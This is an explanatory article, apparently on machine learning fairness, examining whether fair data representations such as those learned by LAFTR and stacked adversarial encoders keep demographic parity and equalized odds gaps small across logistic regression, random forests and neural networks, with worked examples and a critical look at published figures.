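# Do Fair Representations Stay Fair with Other Classifiers? Evidence from Linear Models, Random Forests and Other Learners

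## What a fair representation is and what it promises

A fair representation is a version of a dataset transformed so that it no longer carries information about a sensitive attribute, such as sex, race or age band, but keeps as much other information as possible. It suits a common situation in which one party holds records about people and other parties want to use them to predict things, such as who will repay a loan or need a hospital bed. The first party, the data producer, runs each record through a function called an encoder and releases only the output, the representation. The other parties, the data consumers, use it to train whatever models they like, called downstream classifiers, with no fairness constraint of their own.

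*Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the first learning method based on this division of labour between an impartial party and vendors. *Provably Fair Representations* (McNamara, Ong and Williamson, 2017) gave a concrete example in which a credit bureau produces the data, a bank uses it, and a government authority oversees both. The bureau never has to see the bank's repayment records. *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) placed the same arrangement inside one company. The leadership sets the fairness criterion, one team cleans the user data, and the engineering, sales and marketing teams build on the result. If every team worked from raw data, the leadership would have to audit every model separately.

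The two other routes to fair decisions are to impose a fairness constraint while training a classifier and to adjust the decisions of a finished one. The textbook chapter *Classification* notes that the first can give the most accurate fair classifier but requires access to the raw data and the training process, and that the second typically sets different acceptance thresholds for different groups. A fair representation needs neither step, because its effect is supposed to be model-agnostic, meaning that it holds for any type of classifier trained on it. Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024) argued in *10 Years of Fair Representations* that the approach's only unique advantage is the separation between producer and consumer, since anyone who controls the whole process has better-understood tools. If they are right, there is little reason to use a representation whose fairness depends on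 the consumer's choice of classifier.

### Why deleting the sensitive column is not enough

A simpler alternative is to delete the column for sex or race and release the rest. This fails because other columns carry the same information. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, called such substitutes redundant encodings. The classic case is redlining, in which lenders used an applicant's neighbourhood as a stand-in for race. In Adult, a census dataset used in much of the research below, the column for a person's position in the household includes the values "husband" and "wife", which indicate sex.

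Columns that each reveal little about sex can together predict it accurately. If a feature has a bell-shaped distribution and its average differs between men and women by a fifth of a standard deviation, the best possible guess of sex from that feature is right 54% of the time, given equal numbers of each. With 100 independent features of the same kind, the figure is 84%, and with 400 it is 98%. A classifier trained to predict income will use this pattern if sex helps to predict income, even if nobody intends it to.

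Deleting every correlated column as well would solve the problem, but Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021) warned in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* that it might drastically reduce the usefulness of the data. An encoder instead alters the columns jointly, aiming to remove information about the sensitive attribute while keeping what helps predict other things.

### Three measures of unfairness

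The demographic parity gap is the absolute difference between two groups' rates of positive decisions. If a bank approves 45 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the gap is 0.15. The gap does not depend on who would have repaid.

Hardt and colleagues objected that the measure permits a lender to accept qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, so long as the percentages match. They also objected that it rules out a perfect predictor whenever the groups differ in their true outcomes. Their alternative, equalized odds, compares people with the same outcome. It requires both the true positive rate (the share of actual repayers whom the lender approves) and the false positive rate (the share of actual defaulters whom it approves) to match across groups. The equalized odds gap is the larger of the two differences between groups. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) gives an example with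 true positive rates of 0.7 and 0.4 and false positive rates of 0.2 and 0.4. The differences are 0.3 and 0.2, so the gap is 0.3.

Equal opportunity is a weaker requirement that compares only true positive rates. In the same example, the equal opportunity gap is also 0.3. If the second group's true positive rate rose to 0.7 and nothing else changed, the equal opportunity gap would fall to zero, but the equalized odds gap would still be 0.2.

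A classifier can be fair by one measure and unfair by another. Suppose the original four rates still hold and each group has 100 applicants, 40 of whom would repay. The bank then approves 28 repayers and 12 defaulters in the first group, and 16 repayers and 24 defaulters in the second. The demographic parity gap is zero because the bank approves 40 applicants from each group, but it rejects 24 of the 40 repayers in the second group and only 12 of the 40 in the first.

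Published numbers for equalized odds may not be comparable, because papers compute the gap differently. Le Quy and colleagues add the two differences, which would give 0.5 here. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, take half the sum, which would give 0.25. They also observe that almost all work on fair representations aims at demographic parity. Demographic parity is convenient for a producer, who can pursue it without knowing the labels that consumers will later predict.

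### The datasets that recur

Most of the evidence comes from a handful of datasets. COMPAS is named after a commercial risk score that American courts have used to assess defendants. Folktables is a collection of prediction tasks drawn from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey (ACS). Heritage Health comes from a public prediction contest.

| Dataset | Records | Origin | Usual label | Usual sensitive attribute |
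|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 | US Current Population Survey, March 1994 | Income above $50,000 | Sex |
| German Credit | 1,000 | German bank customers, 1973–1975 | Good or bad credit risk | Age or sex |
| COMPAS | 7,214 | Defendants in Broward County, Florida, 2013–2014 | Reoffending within two years | Race |
| ACS/Folktables | 372,553 in a 2014 California subset | American Community Survey | Income, employment and others | Sex |
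| Heritage Health | 147,473 | Patients in a contest dataset | Any days in hospital, or an index of chronic illness | Age |

*Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) calls Adult and COMPAS the two most popular datasets in the field. Both are old, but *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) still used them, along with German Credit, as three of its four benchmarks. The ACS data are newer and larger. *FFB* (2023) describes several prediction tasks that they offer on the same kind of record, which makes them useful for testing one representation on more than one label.

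Adult's base rates matter for interpreting almost every result on it. According to the counts in *Towards Algorithmic Fairness by means of Instance-level Data Re-weighting* (2023), 9,918 of 32,650 men and 1,769 of 16,192 women have a high income, or about 30% and 11%. A perfect classifier would therefore have a demographic parity gap of about 0.19 and an equalized odds gap of zero. A classifier that predicts low income for everybody has neither gap and is still right 76% of the time. An accuracy of 80% on Adult is therefore modest, and a small gap means little until one knows how far the classifier's accuracy exceeds 76%. Many researchers drop the 3,620 records with missing values and work with the remaining 45,222, which shifts these figures slightly.

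German Credit has a different weakness, which is that only 190 of its 1,000 customers are 25 or younger. A test set of one fifth of the data holds about 38 of them, and changing the decision for one person moves that group's approval rate by more than two and a half percentage points, so small differences between methods on this dataset are mostly noise.

### Learning Fair Representations: people as mixtures of prototypes

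The method of Zemel and colleagues describes each person by their closeness to a small set of prototypes. A prototype is a point in the same space as the original records, so one can think of it as a typical person with a typical age, education and so on. The encoder measures the distance d(x, vₖ) from a record x to each prototype vₖ and turns the distances into probabilities:

P(Z = k | x) = exp(−d(x, vₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(−d(x, vⱼ))

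With ten prototypes, each person becomes ten numbers that add up to one, and the nearest prototype gets the largest number. Training moves the prototypes and adjusts how much each original column counts towards the distance to minimise a weighted sum of three losses.

For each prototype, the fairness loss takes the absolute difference between the average probability in the protected group and the average among everybody else, then adds up these differences. It is zero when the two averages are equal for every prototype. The reconstruction loss is the squared error in rebuilding the original record as a blend of prototypes, and it keeps the encoder from discarding all the information in the record. The prediction loss measures how well the representation predicts a label known at training time, such as income. Each prototype has a weight between 0 and 1, and a person's predicted score is found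 by multiplying each weight by the person's probability for that prototype and adding up the ten products. Later authors call predicting this label the proxy task.

Zemel and colleagues wrote that one can use such a representation to "turn any classification algorithm into a fair classifier" simply by applying the algorithm to the cleaned data. Later methods replaced prototypes with neural networks, often trained against an adversary that tries to predict the sensitive attribute, but the claim has stayed much the same.

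The 2013 experiments trained only linear models on the representation, whether to predict income, age or the sensitive attribute itself. On Adult, German Credit and Heritage Health, the method reduced discrimination to very low values while keeping accuracy fairly high. On Adult, the average probability of being assigned to any given prototype differed between the sexes by at most 0.0027. The team also trained an encoder on Adult with income as the label, then used the representation to predict age. Compared with a linear predictor on the original data, accuracy fell by less than 7% and discrimination by more than 97%. But Cerrato and colleagues, who ran a far larger set of tests in 2024, concluded that methods whose encoders involve no randomness or rounding have "serious issues in removing sensitive information".

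The proof of fairness in the 2013 paper has the same restriction. It shows that if the two groups have equal average probabilities for every prototype, they also have equal average scores. Zemel and colleagues stated that this follows from the linear form of the prediction. The result would cover any classifier if the producer drew one prototype at random for each person, according to that person's probabilities, and released only the draw. The draws would then have the same distribution in both groups, so no classifier could use them to tell the groups apart. In the age experiment, though, the team passed on the probabilities themselves, which can have equal averages in both groups but very different distributions.

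### What different classifiers can pick up

A representation can have zero fairness loss and still reveal each person's sex, as a made-up example shows. Suppose there are two prototypes and equal numbers of men and women. Every woman has a probability of 0.5 for the first prototype, while half of the men have 0.1 and the other half 0.9. The average is 0.5 for both sexes, so the fairness loss is zero. Yet each person's sex can be read from the probabilities, because every woman has 0.5 and no man does. Whether a classifier uses this pattern depends on its type.

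Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Its decision changes only when the total crosses a cut-off, so the boundary is a flat plane in feature space. In the example, a logistic regression fitted to predict sex finds no upward or downward trend and does no better than chance. It can still produce unequal decisions when a consumer trains it for another purpose. A cut-off at 0.7, for example, accepts half of the men and none of the women. But it cannot single out the middle of the range unless somebody adds a feature for that.

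A decision tree tests one feature at a time, such as "above 0.3" and then "below 0.7". Those two tests separate the sexes perfectly here. A random forest grows many trees, each on a random resample of the data and with a random choice of features at each split, and averages their votes. Boosting grows trees in sequence, fitting each one to the errors of the earlier ones. Both methods can pick up bands, thresholds and interactions, where the meaning of one feature depends on the value of another. *Classification* reports the conventional wisdom that boosted trees often come close to the best possible predictor on tables with many more rows than columns, and most of the datasets above have that shape.

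A small neural network passes weighted sums of the features through a nonlinear function (one whose graph is not a straight line) and combines the results, perhaps over two or three layers. With enough units it too can isolate the middle band, and its boundaries are smooth and curved, while a tree's are box-shaped. A less flexible model can still do better. A tree can approximate a slanted straight boundary only as a staircase, which takes many splits and a lot of data, so on a small dataset logistic regression may extract more from a linear pattern than a forest does.

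The verdict on a representation therefore depends heavily on the choice of test model. The linear check that Zemel and colleagues used for the sensitive attribute would score exactly 0.5, the level of chance, on the two-prototype example. McNamara and colleagues pointed out that a consumer who cares only about accuracy may have an incentive to demonstrate fairness with a weak learner, since that makes the representation look fair. Chouldechova and Roth (2018) also warned in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, their report on a workshop of about fifty experts, that downstream users may recover the protected attribute if their models are more powerful than those the producer used to hide it.

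### Learner, task and population

The learner, the task and the population can all still change after the producer has fixed the encoder, and the literature often uses the word "downstream" without distinguishing between these changes. The learner changes when, for example, a consumer trains a random forest on the same people and label for which the producer had tested a logistic regression. The task changes when the consumer predicts something else about those people, such as employment instead of income. Pouget and colleagues call any task that was unavailable during the encoder's training a transfer task. The population changes when the model is used on different people, such as those in another city or ten years later.

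Lechner and colleagues proved that no representation can guarantee fairness under every change of population. The only classifiers certain to satisfy demographic parity on all populations are constant ones, which give everybody the same answer. Their example is university admissions, where the pool of applicants differs between programmes and from year to year. They also found that, even when the population doesn't change, no representation can both allow accurate predictions on two different tasks and guarantee equalized odds on both, except in trivial cases.

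Neither result rules out a guarantee of demographic parity across learners on a fixed population, which is the kind of guarantee later work has usually given. Luo, Hoag and Thomas (2023), in *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees*, call a representation fair at level ε if the demographic parity gap stays at or below ε for every downstream model and every downstream task. They assume that all tasks share the same population, meaning the same joint distribution of features and sensitive attribute. The main question here is whether a representation that yields small gaps with one type of classifier also does so with the others.

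"Any classifier" has more than one meaning. Lechner and colleagues distinguish a malicious consumer, who sets out to discriminate, from an accuracy-driven one, who only minimises prediction error. Protecting against a malicious consumer requires every possible function of the representation to be fair, while protecting against an accuracy-driven one requires this only of the accurate functions. Taken literally, the 2013 promise covers both, but an experiment that trains a logistic regression and a random forest to predict income tests only the accuracy-driven case. Even if both models have small gaps, the representation may still hold enough information about sex for a classifier to discriminate when it is trained on a different label or by a malicious consumer.

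## The theorem that covers every classifier, and its conditions

A guarantee against malicious consumers is possible in principle. For any representation and any fixed population, no downstream classifier's demographic parity gap can exceed a certain limit, whatever the classifier's type or the label it predicts. The limit depends only on how well the best possible predictor could infer the sensitive attribute from the representation. Producers usually can't compute how well that predictor would do, so they train an adversary as a stand-in for it. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) presents a method called LAFTR based on this idea.

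### How LAFTR trains an encoder

LAFTR trains four small neural networks together. The encoder turns each record into a representation, Z. The label predictor learns to predict the proxy task's label from Z, and the adversary learns to predict the sensitive attribute, S, from Z. An optional decoder learns to rebuild the original record from Z and S. The label predictor simulates a consumer who cares only about accuracy, and the adversary simulates one who wants to discriminate.

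A single quantity ties the four together:

L = α × (prediction error) + β × (reconstruction error) + γ × (adversary's score)

The encoder, label predictor and decoder are trained to minimize L, while the adversary is trained to maximize it by raising its own score. The producer chooses the weights α, β and γ. A larger γ removes more information about S but usually lowers accuracy.

For each batch of 64 records, training first adjusts the weights of the encoder, label predictor and decoder slightly to reduce L, while the adversary stays fixed. It then adjusts the adversary's weights to improve its predictions of S from the new representations. After up to 1,000 passes through the data, the producer keeps the encoder and discards the other three networks.

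Many similar methods make both adjustments at once using gradient reversal. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) introduced it to make a classifier trained on one kind of data (say, film reviews) work on another (book reviews). A neural network learns from gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would affect the error. It calculates them backwards, from the output to the input. A gradient reversal layer sits between the encoder and the adversary. It passes Z forward unchanged, but multiplies the gradient by a negative number, −λ, on the way back. The adversary therefore learns in the normal way, while the encoder receives the reversed gradient and changes Z to increase the adversary's error. *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, 2017)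 used this layer to remove information about sex from a network trained on Adult.

### Matching the adversary to the fairness measure

For demographic parity, LAFTR's adversary maximises this score:

1 − (average error in group 0 + average error in group 1)

Random guessing scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1. Both groups count equally regardless of size, so the score equals 2 × BA − 1, where BA is the adversary's balanced accuracy.

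Earlier adversarial methods used cross-entropy, a standard loss that averages over all records and so gives more weight to the larger group. Madras and colleagues show the danger with a representation that has only two values, 0 and 1. The larger group makes up 95% of the population, and about 3% of its members have the value 1, compared with 40% of the smaller group. Most people with the value 1 still belong to the larger group, so an adversary trained with cross-entropy predicts "larger group" for everyone, as if the representation held no information about group membership. Yet a consumer who accepts only people with the value 1 would produce a gap of 0.37 between the two groups' acceptance rates.

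For equalized odds, the adversary also receives each person's true label. Its score is 2 minus the sum of four average errors, one for each combination of group and label. For equal opportunity, the score includes only people with the favourable label.

Beutel and colleagues got a similar effect by changing the adversary's training data. On Adult, training it only on people with high incomes did the most to equalise true positive rates, and training it only on people with low incomes did the most to equalise the rates of correct low-income predictions. In most cases, 500 examples with a known sex, or 1.5% of the training data, were enough for the adversary to have a significant effect. Using equal numbers of men and women in the adversary's data made training more stable and the results fairer but less accurate.

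### Deriving the bound

Take any classifier g whose only input is Z. Let r₀ and r₁ be the shares of groups 0 and 1 that it accepts, and suppose that r₁ is at least as large as r₀. Anyone can turn g into a predictor of S by guessing "group 1" for each person it accepts and "group 0" for each person it rejects. These guesses are right for a share r₁ of group 1 and a share 1 − r₀ of group 0, so their balanced accuracy is

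BA = ½ × (r₁ + 1 − r₀) = ½ + ½ × (r₁ − r₀)

The difference r₁ − r₀ is the demographic parity gap of g, which therefore equals 2 × BA − 1. If g favours group 0 instead, swapping the guesses gives the same result. The best possible predictor of S, written h*, is at least as accurate as this one, so

demographic parity gap of g ≤ 2 × BA(h*) − 1

The proof applies to any g that uses only Z, whether g is a logistic regression, a random forest or a rule written by hand, and whichever label it predicts. It no longer applies if a bank adds its own customer records to the released data.

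For each value of Z, the best predictor, h*, guesses the group in which that value is more common. *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2023) notes that its balanced accuracy is ½ plus half the total variation distance between the two groups' representations. For a representation with a finite number of values, this distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between each value's shares in the two groups. The right-hand side of the bound equals this distance. No smaller bound holds for every classifier, because a consumer can reach this one by accepting the people whom h* assigns to group 1 and rejecting the rest.

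The result has earlier forms. In *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014), Feldman, Friedler and colleagues started from the American "80% rule". Under this rule, a selection process is suspect if one group's selection rate is at most 80% of the other's. They proved that if a classifier breaks the rule while accepting a share β of the disadvantaged group, someone can predict group membership with a balanced error rate (1 minus balanced accuracy) of at most ½ − β/8. If β is 0.4, for example, the other group's rate is at least 0.5, so the gap is at least 0.1 and the balanced error rate is at most 0.45. McNamara and colleagues then proved the tight bound for every decision based on a cleaned dataset. Madras and colleagues connected the bound to the adversary's training objective and added a version for equalized odds.

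### An example with three values

Suppose Z takes only three values, with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in group 0 and 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 in group 1. The absolute differences are 0.2, 0 and 0.2, and half their sum, 0.2, is the total variation distance.

The best predictor guesses group 0 for the first value and group 1 for the third. The second value is equally common in both groups, so either guess gives the same balanced accuracy. If the predictor guesses group 1 there, it correctly classifies 50% of group 0 and 70% of group 1, for a balanced accuracy of 0.6. The bound is 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2, as expected.

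A classifier that gives a fixed answer for each value has only eight options:

| Values accepted | Share of group 0 accepted | Share of group 1 accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| First and second | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| First and third | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Second and third | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| All | 1 | 1 | 0 |

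Accepting only the third value gives the maximum gap of 0.2. No learning algorithm, however complicated, can produce a larger gap, because its output is always one of these eight rules or a random mixture of them.

The bound limits the difference between acceptance rates but not their ratio. Accepting only the third value gives group 0 half the acceptance rate of group 1, which breaks the 80% rule. The ratio can be far worse even when the bound is tiny. If 1% of one group has a value of Z that nobody in the other group has, and the groups are otherwise almost identical, the total variation distance is about 0.01. A consumer who accepts only people with that value accepts nobody from the other group. McNamara and colleagues proved a separate bound for the ratio, which depends on the single value of Z that most strongly indicates membership of one group.

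### The trained adversary is not the best possible one

The theorem is about h*, but LAFTR trains an ordinary neural network, h. Since h cannot be more accurate than h*, its score cannot exceed the true limit and may be far below it. An adversary's failure therefore does not prove that every classifier is fair, although its success proves that an unfair one exists. Madras and colleagues acknowledge that if the adversary is too weak, the producer will underestimate the unfairness a malicious consumer could cause.

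The adversary may fall short because it belongs to a limited class of models. In the earlier two-prototype example, a logistic regression adversary would do no better than chance, but a small decision tree could identify everyone's sex. Even the best score any model in a class can reach is a valid bound only for consumers who use models from that class.

The theory behind gradient reversal has the same limitation. Ganin and colleagues use the H-divergence, which is twice the largest difference in acceptance rates that any classifier in a chosen class H can produce between two populations. If H contains only linear classifiers, a random forest could still accept the two populations at different rates when the divergence is zero. LAFTR's adversary had one hidden layer, with 8 units for Adult and 20 for Heritage Health. Even if training had found the best network of that size, the resulting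 bound would not have applied to a forest with hundreds of trees.

An adversary can also fail to find the best model in its own class. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained an encoder to predict whether tweets had positive or negative sentiment, with an adversary that tried to predict the writer's race (which an earlier dataset had inferred from dialect and location). After 50 passes through the data, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, about chance. They then fixed the encoder and trained a probe, a new network with the adversary's architecture, on the same data. It reached 56.0%. Because the two racial groups were the same size, accuracy equals balanced accuracy, and the probe is itself a classifier with a demographic parity gap of about 0.12. The adversary's accuracy had suggested a gap close to zero. When the encoder's main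 task was to predict whether a tweet mentioned another user, the probe reached 63.1%, a gap of 0.26.

One likely reason is that the adversary has to adapt to an encoder that changes at every step, while the probe can train for as long as it needs on a fixed one. Elazar and Goldberg tried adversaries with up to 8,000 hidden units, gave the adversary more weight and used several adversaries at once. These changes reduced the leakage but did not eliminate it. Adversarial training did help, since without it a probe had predicted race with 64.5% accuracy in the sentiment experiment. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) also reports that a separate classifier could still recover attributes after adversarial training, and names limited adversary capacity as one of the causes.

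Computing h* directly would avoid the problem, but it requires knowing how common every possible representation is in each group. Jovanović and colleagues point out that this is intractable for neural network encoders, so they restrict the encoder to a finite set of outputs to compute a certificate.

### The same population, and for equalized odds the same label

The shares in the bound describe a particular population. Suppose a producer releases the encoder from the three-value example, and a consumer uses it in another city, where the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in group 0 and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 in group 1. The total variation distance is now 0.4, and the rule that accepts only the third value has a gap of 0.4 instead of 0.2, although neither the encoder nor the classifier has changed. Lechner and colleagues use an extreme shift of this kind in their impossibility proof. For any rule that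 accepts some people and rejects others, they construct a population in which everyone in one group is accepted and everyone in the other is rejected.

They also describe a training set with 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other, and a bank branch where 80 people from the first group and 37 from the second apply for loans. The gap compares rates within each group, so the change in the ratio does not affect the bound, although they treat it as a problem in itself. It matters only if the branch's applicants differ from the other members of their own group. The small numbers do matter, because if the bank accepts half of all applicants and the true gap is zero, chance alone will make the groups' acceptance rates differ by ten percentage points or more about a third of the time.

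Equalized odds adds the condition that the producer must know people's true labels to compute the bound. The proof is the same, except that it applies once to people whose true label is positive and once to those whose true label is negative. LAFTR adds the two differences, so its bound is the sum of two total variation distances, one for each label.

A representation can be perfect for demographic parity and still fail completely on equalized odds. Suppose the representation has the value A for half of each group and B for the other half. Every classifier then has a demographic parity gap of zero. Suppose also that in group 0 the people with A would repay a loan and those with B would default, while in group 1 the reverse is true. A bank that accepts everyone with A accepts all the repayers and no defaulters in group 0, and all the defaulters and no repayers in group 1. If the consumer predicts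 a different label, the people in each label category change, so a bound on the equalized odds gap computed for the original label no longer applies.

### What LAFTR's experiments tested

Madras and colleagues first tested LAFTR on Adult, with income as the label and sex as the sensitive attribute. They trained an encoder, froze it, and trained, without a fairness constraint, a new neural network on its output. They repeated this with different values of γ and reported medians over seven runs. When the gap was small, the adversary designed for a given fairness measure tended to give the best accuracy on that measure. The results were less consistent at larger gaps, which they attributed to unstable training.

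The second experiment used Heritage Health, with age (above or below 70) as the sensitive attribute. The team trained the encoder for equalized odds using an index of chronic illness as the label. They then trained new networks on the representation for ten transfer tasks, each of which was to predict whether a patient had filed an insurance claim for a particular type of condition. For comparison, they trained a network directly on the original data and used three other kinds of representation. Averaging their results over the ten tasks gives the following figures, where the equalized odds gap is the sum of the two differences:

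| Representation | Average equalized odds gap | Accuracy of a new network at predicting age group |
|---|---|---|
| None (original data) | 0.261 | not reported |
| From an ordinary network | 0.244 | 0.787 |
| From a network with a fairness penalty on its predictions | 0.232 | 0.784 |
| From a network whose adversary saw only predictions and labels | 0.249 | 0.786–0.787 |
| LAFTR | 0.158 | 0.761 |

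LAFTR had the smallest gap on seven of the ten tasks, and its accuracy was only slightly lower than that of the other methods. The average reduction relative to the original data is given as about 20% in the paper's text, but is about 41% when calculated from its task-by-task figures. The reduction varied a lot. For one group of conditions the gap fell from 0.181 to 0.051, and for another only from 0.510 to 0.439.

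The comparison with the fourth row supports giving the adversary access to Z. An adversary that receives only the label predictor's output can penalise that classifier's unfairness, but it cannot detect information in Z that the classifier does not use and a later one might.

The equalized odds theorem does not cover these ten results, because their labels differ from the one used to train the encoder, but they are evidence that fairness can carry over to related tasks in practice. The representation still contained some information about age. The new network predicted the age group correctly 76.1% of the time, while always guessing the larger group would be right about 74% of the time. Because the smaller group makes up 26% of patients, that improvement is possible only if some classifier has a demographic parity gap of at least 0.08. Some of this is expected, since an encoder trained for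 equalized odds may keep age information that is related to the label.

The experiments provide little evidence about other types of classifier. Every downstream model was a neural network with one hidden layer, half as wide as the representation (4 units for Adult and 10 for Heritage Health). These networks were smaller than the adversary, so in principle the adversary could also have learned anything they could about the sensitive attribute. Madras and colleagues did not train logistic regression, decision trees, random forests, boosted ensembles or larger networks on the representations. For those learners, the claim of fairness depended on the theorem, which requires an optimal adversary. Nobody had checked that condition, and LAFTR later did poorly in a direct test with logistic regression and random forests.

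## A direct test with logistic regression and random forests

Kenfack, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Stacked Auto-Encoders for Fair Representation Learning*, ran the comparison that the LAFTR experiments lacked. They call fair representation learning "a model-agnostic approach to mitigate unfairness", meaning that it can be used with classifiers other than neural networks. To check this, they trained a logistic regression and a random forest on representations from two adversarial methods. The paper was a workshop poster at the 2021 International Conference on Machine Learning, and the test takes up one table and two paragraphs.

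### How stacking works

The theorem requires the best possible adversary, but ordinary training rarely finds it. Kenfack and colleagues try to get closer to it by training in stages. An encoder first compresses each record into 20 numbers for Adult, or 15 for German Credit. As in LAFTR, it learns to help a label predictor and to defeat an adversary. The team then fixes this encoder and trains a second one to compress its output to 8 numbers, which are all that consumers receive. The second encoder trains against a new adversary, which may find information that the first adversary missed.

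There is good reason to expect some benefit, because the later encoder receives only the earlier one's output. Any classifier that uses the later encoder's 8 numbers is therefore also a possible classifier on the earlier encoder's 20, so the largest possible demographic parity gap cannot rise from one stage to the next. Whether it falls depends on whether the new adversary finds remaining information about group membership.

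The baseline had the same layer sizes but a single adversary, which received only the final 8 numbers as input. It belongs to the same family as LAFTR, though the paper's formula for demographic parity uses cross-entropy, a loss that Madras and colleagues had warned against using when one group is larger. Every adversary had one hidden layer of 20 units. For the test with logistic regression and random forests, the team gave the adversary and the label predictor equal weight, left out the reconstruction error and did no tuning.

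### The results for both learners

The sensitive attribute was sex. The team used five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other four. These are the demographic parity gaps, with standard deviations:

| Representation | Adult, logistic regression | Adult, random forest | German Credit, logistic regression | German Credit, random forest |
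|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw data) | 0.53 ± 0.008 | 0.54 ± 0.001 | 0.36 ± 0.08 | 0.27 ± 0.03 |
| Single adversary | 0.51 ± 0.009 | 0.49 ± 0.001 | 0.33 ± 0.09 | 0.23 ± 0.06 |
| Stacked | 0.21 ± 0.004 | 0.25 ± 0.007 | 0.08 ± 0.04 | 0.11 ± 0.05 |

Stacking reduced the gap for both learners on both datasets, by between 54% and 78%. Kenfack and colleagues trained the encoder using only neural networks, so this is some evidence that fairness can carry over to other types of model. The forest benefited less than the logistic regression on both datasets. On Adult, the forest's remaining gap was larger by 0.04, several times the standard deviations. The difference on German Credit is too small to interpret.

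The single-adversary baseline reduced the gaps by only 4% to 15%. A bank that trained a forest on this representation would have had nearly the same gap as with the raw data. The table therefore counts against the general claim that adversarial representations are fair with any classifier, even though it favours one such method. The baseline did just as badly with logistic regression, so the problem appears even with a simple learner.

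The comparison may be unfair to the baseline, because the stacked method gets two rounds of adversarial training and a single adversary with a larger weight might have come closer to its results. In a separate experiment with a neural network as the downstream classifier, the team tried adversary weights from 1 to 15 and reported that stacking always gave smaller gaps, with slightly lower accuracy. They did not repeat this for the other two learners.

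### Problems with the numbers

The gap of 0.53 on raw Adult data is hard to believe. It is almost three times the gap a perfect classifier would have, and a classifier could only produce it by predicting a high income for at least 53% of one sex. *FFB* trained ordinary neural networks on Adult ten times, with different data splits and random seeds, and found an average gap of 0.167. Compared with that average, even the stacked representation, with gaps of 0.21 and 0.25, is less fair than untreated data.

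Other figures from the same researchers are also inconsistent with 0.53. The workshop version of the paper charts neural network results, including a network trained on raw Adult data, on a gap scale marked only up to 0.125. A later paper by the same first author charts a logistic regression on raw Adult data, on a scale that stops at 0.22. The 2021 paper does not explain the difference. Weighting the rare high-income records more heavily during training, or computing the gap differently, could produce such a large value, but this is a guess. If the team computed the gaps for all three representations in the same way, the ranking of the methods may still hold, but the sizes of the gaps are not safe to quote as facts about Adult.

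The table also leaves out accuracy, so a small gap might only mean that the representation has lost most of its useful information and the classifier gives nearly everyone the same answer. This can't fully explain the gap of 0.21 on Adult, which means that at least 21% of one sex received a positive prediction. It could explain the result on German Credit, where a classifier that approves all men and 92% of women has a gap of 0.08, and approving everyone is right 70% of the time. In the neural network experiment, the accuracy scale for German Credit starts at 70%.

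German Credit is also too small for fine comparisons. About 310 of its 1,000 customers are women, so each test fold has about 62. If a classifier's true approval rate is 75% for both sexes, chance alone will produce an average gap of about 0.05 in folds of this size. The stacked results of 0.08 and 0.11 are not far above that. *FFB* found an average gap of 0.07 between the sexes without any fairness method, with a standard deviation of 0.04, and advised against using the dataset to assess fairness. The drop from 0.36 to 0.08 is too large to be sampling noise, but ordinary classifiers did not reproduce the starting value of 0.36.

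Results from two learners on two datasets could not establish a claim about all learners, even if every figure were right. Both tasks also used the label the encoder was trained on. Nobody appears to have repeated the test with the stacked method on these datasets.

### LAFTR with five learners

A more careful comparison from the same year found a clearer difference between learners. Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021), in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, tested LAFTR and five other methods on Adult with five types of downstream classifier. They trained each method with a range of settings to get representations with different trade-offs between accuracy and fairness. For each representation, they recorded the average accuracy and the largest demographic parity gap over five runs of the classifier.

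They then gave each method a single score, the share of the achievable combinations of accuracy and fairness that it covers. A perfect method would score 1. A method scores 0 if none of its representations allows better accuracy than guessing with a smaller gap than in the true labels. Their own method, FCRL, adds random noise to the representation and limits how much it reveals about the sensitive attribute, as measured by mutual information. It does not use an adversary.

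| Downstream classifier on Adult | LAFTR | FCRL |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.235 | 0.309 |
| Support vector machine | 0.264 | 0.327 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 0.155 | 0.307 |
| Neural network, two hidden layers | 0.105 | 0.246 |
| Random forest | 0.089 | 0.303 |

LAFTR was the second best of the six methods with logistic regression and the second worst with random forests. A few of its representations gave small gaps with logistic regression or a support vector machine, but forests and neural networks made unfair predictions from them. In Kenfack and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the single-adversary baseline failed with both learners. One likely reason for the difference is that Gupta and colleagues tried several adversary weights, so some of their encoders had removed at least the information that a linear model can use. Not every method is sensitive to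 the learner, since FCRL's score hardly changed between logistic regression and forests.

The same experiments showed that an encoder can hide information without removing it. For two other adversarial methods, a new network with the adversary's architecture could not predict sex from the representation. After standard scaling, which subtracts each feature's average and divides by its standard deviation, the same kind of network predicted it easily. Many consumers routinely scale their data. A decision tree would not need the scaling, because its splits depend only on the order of the values.

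### Would another training run give the same result?

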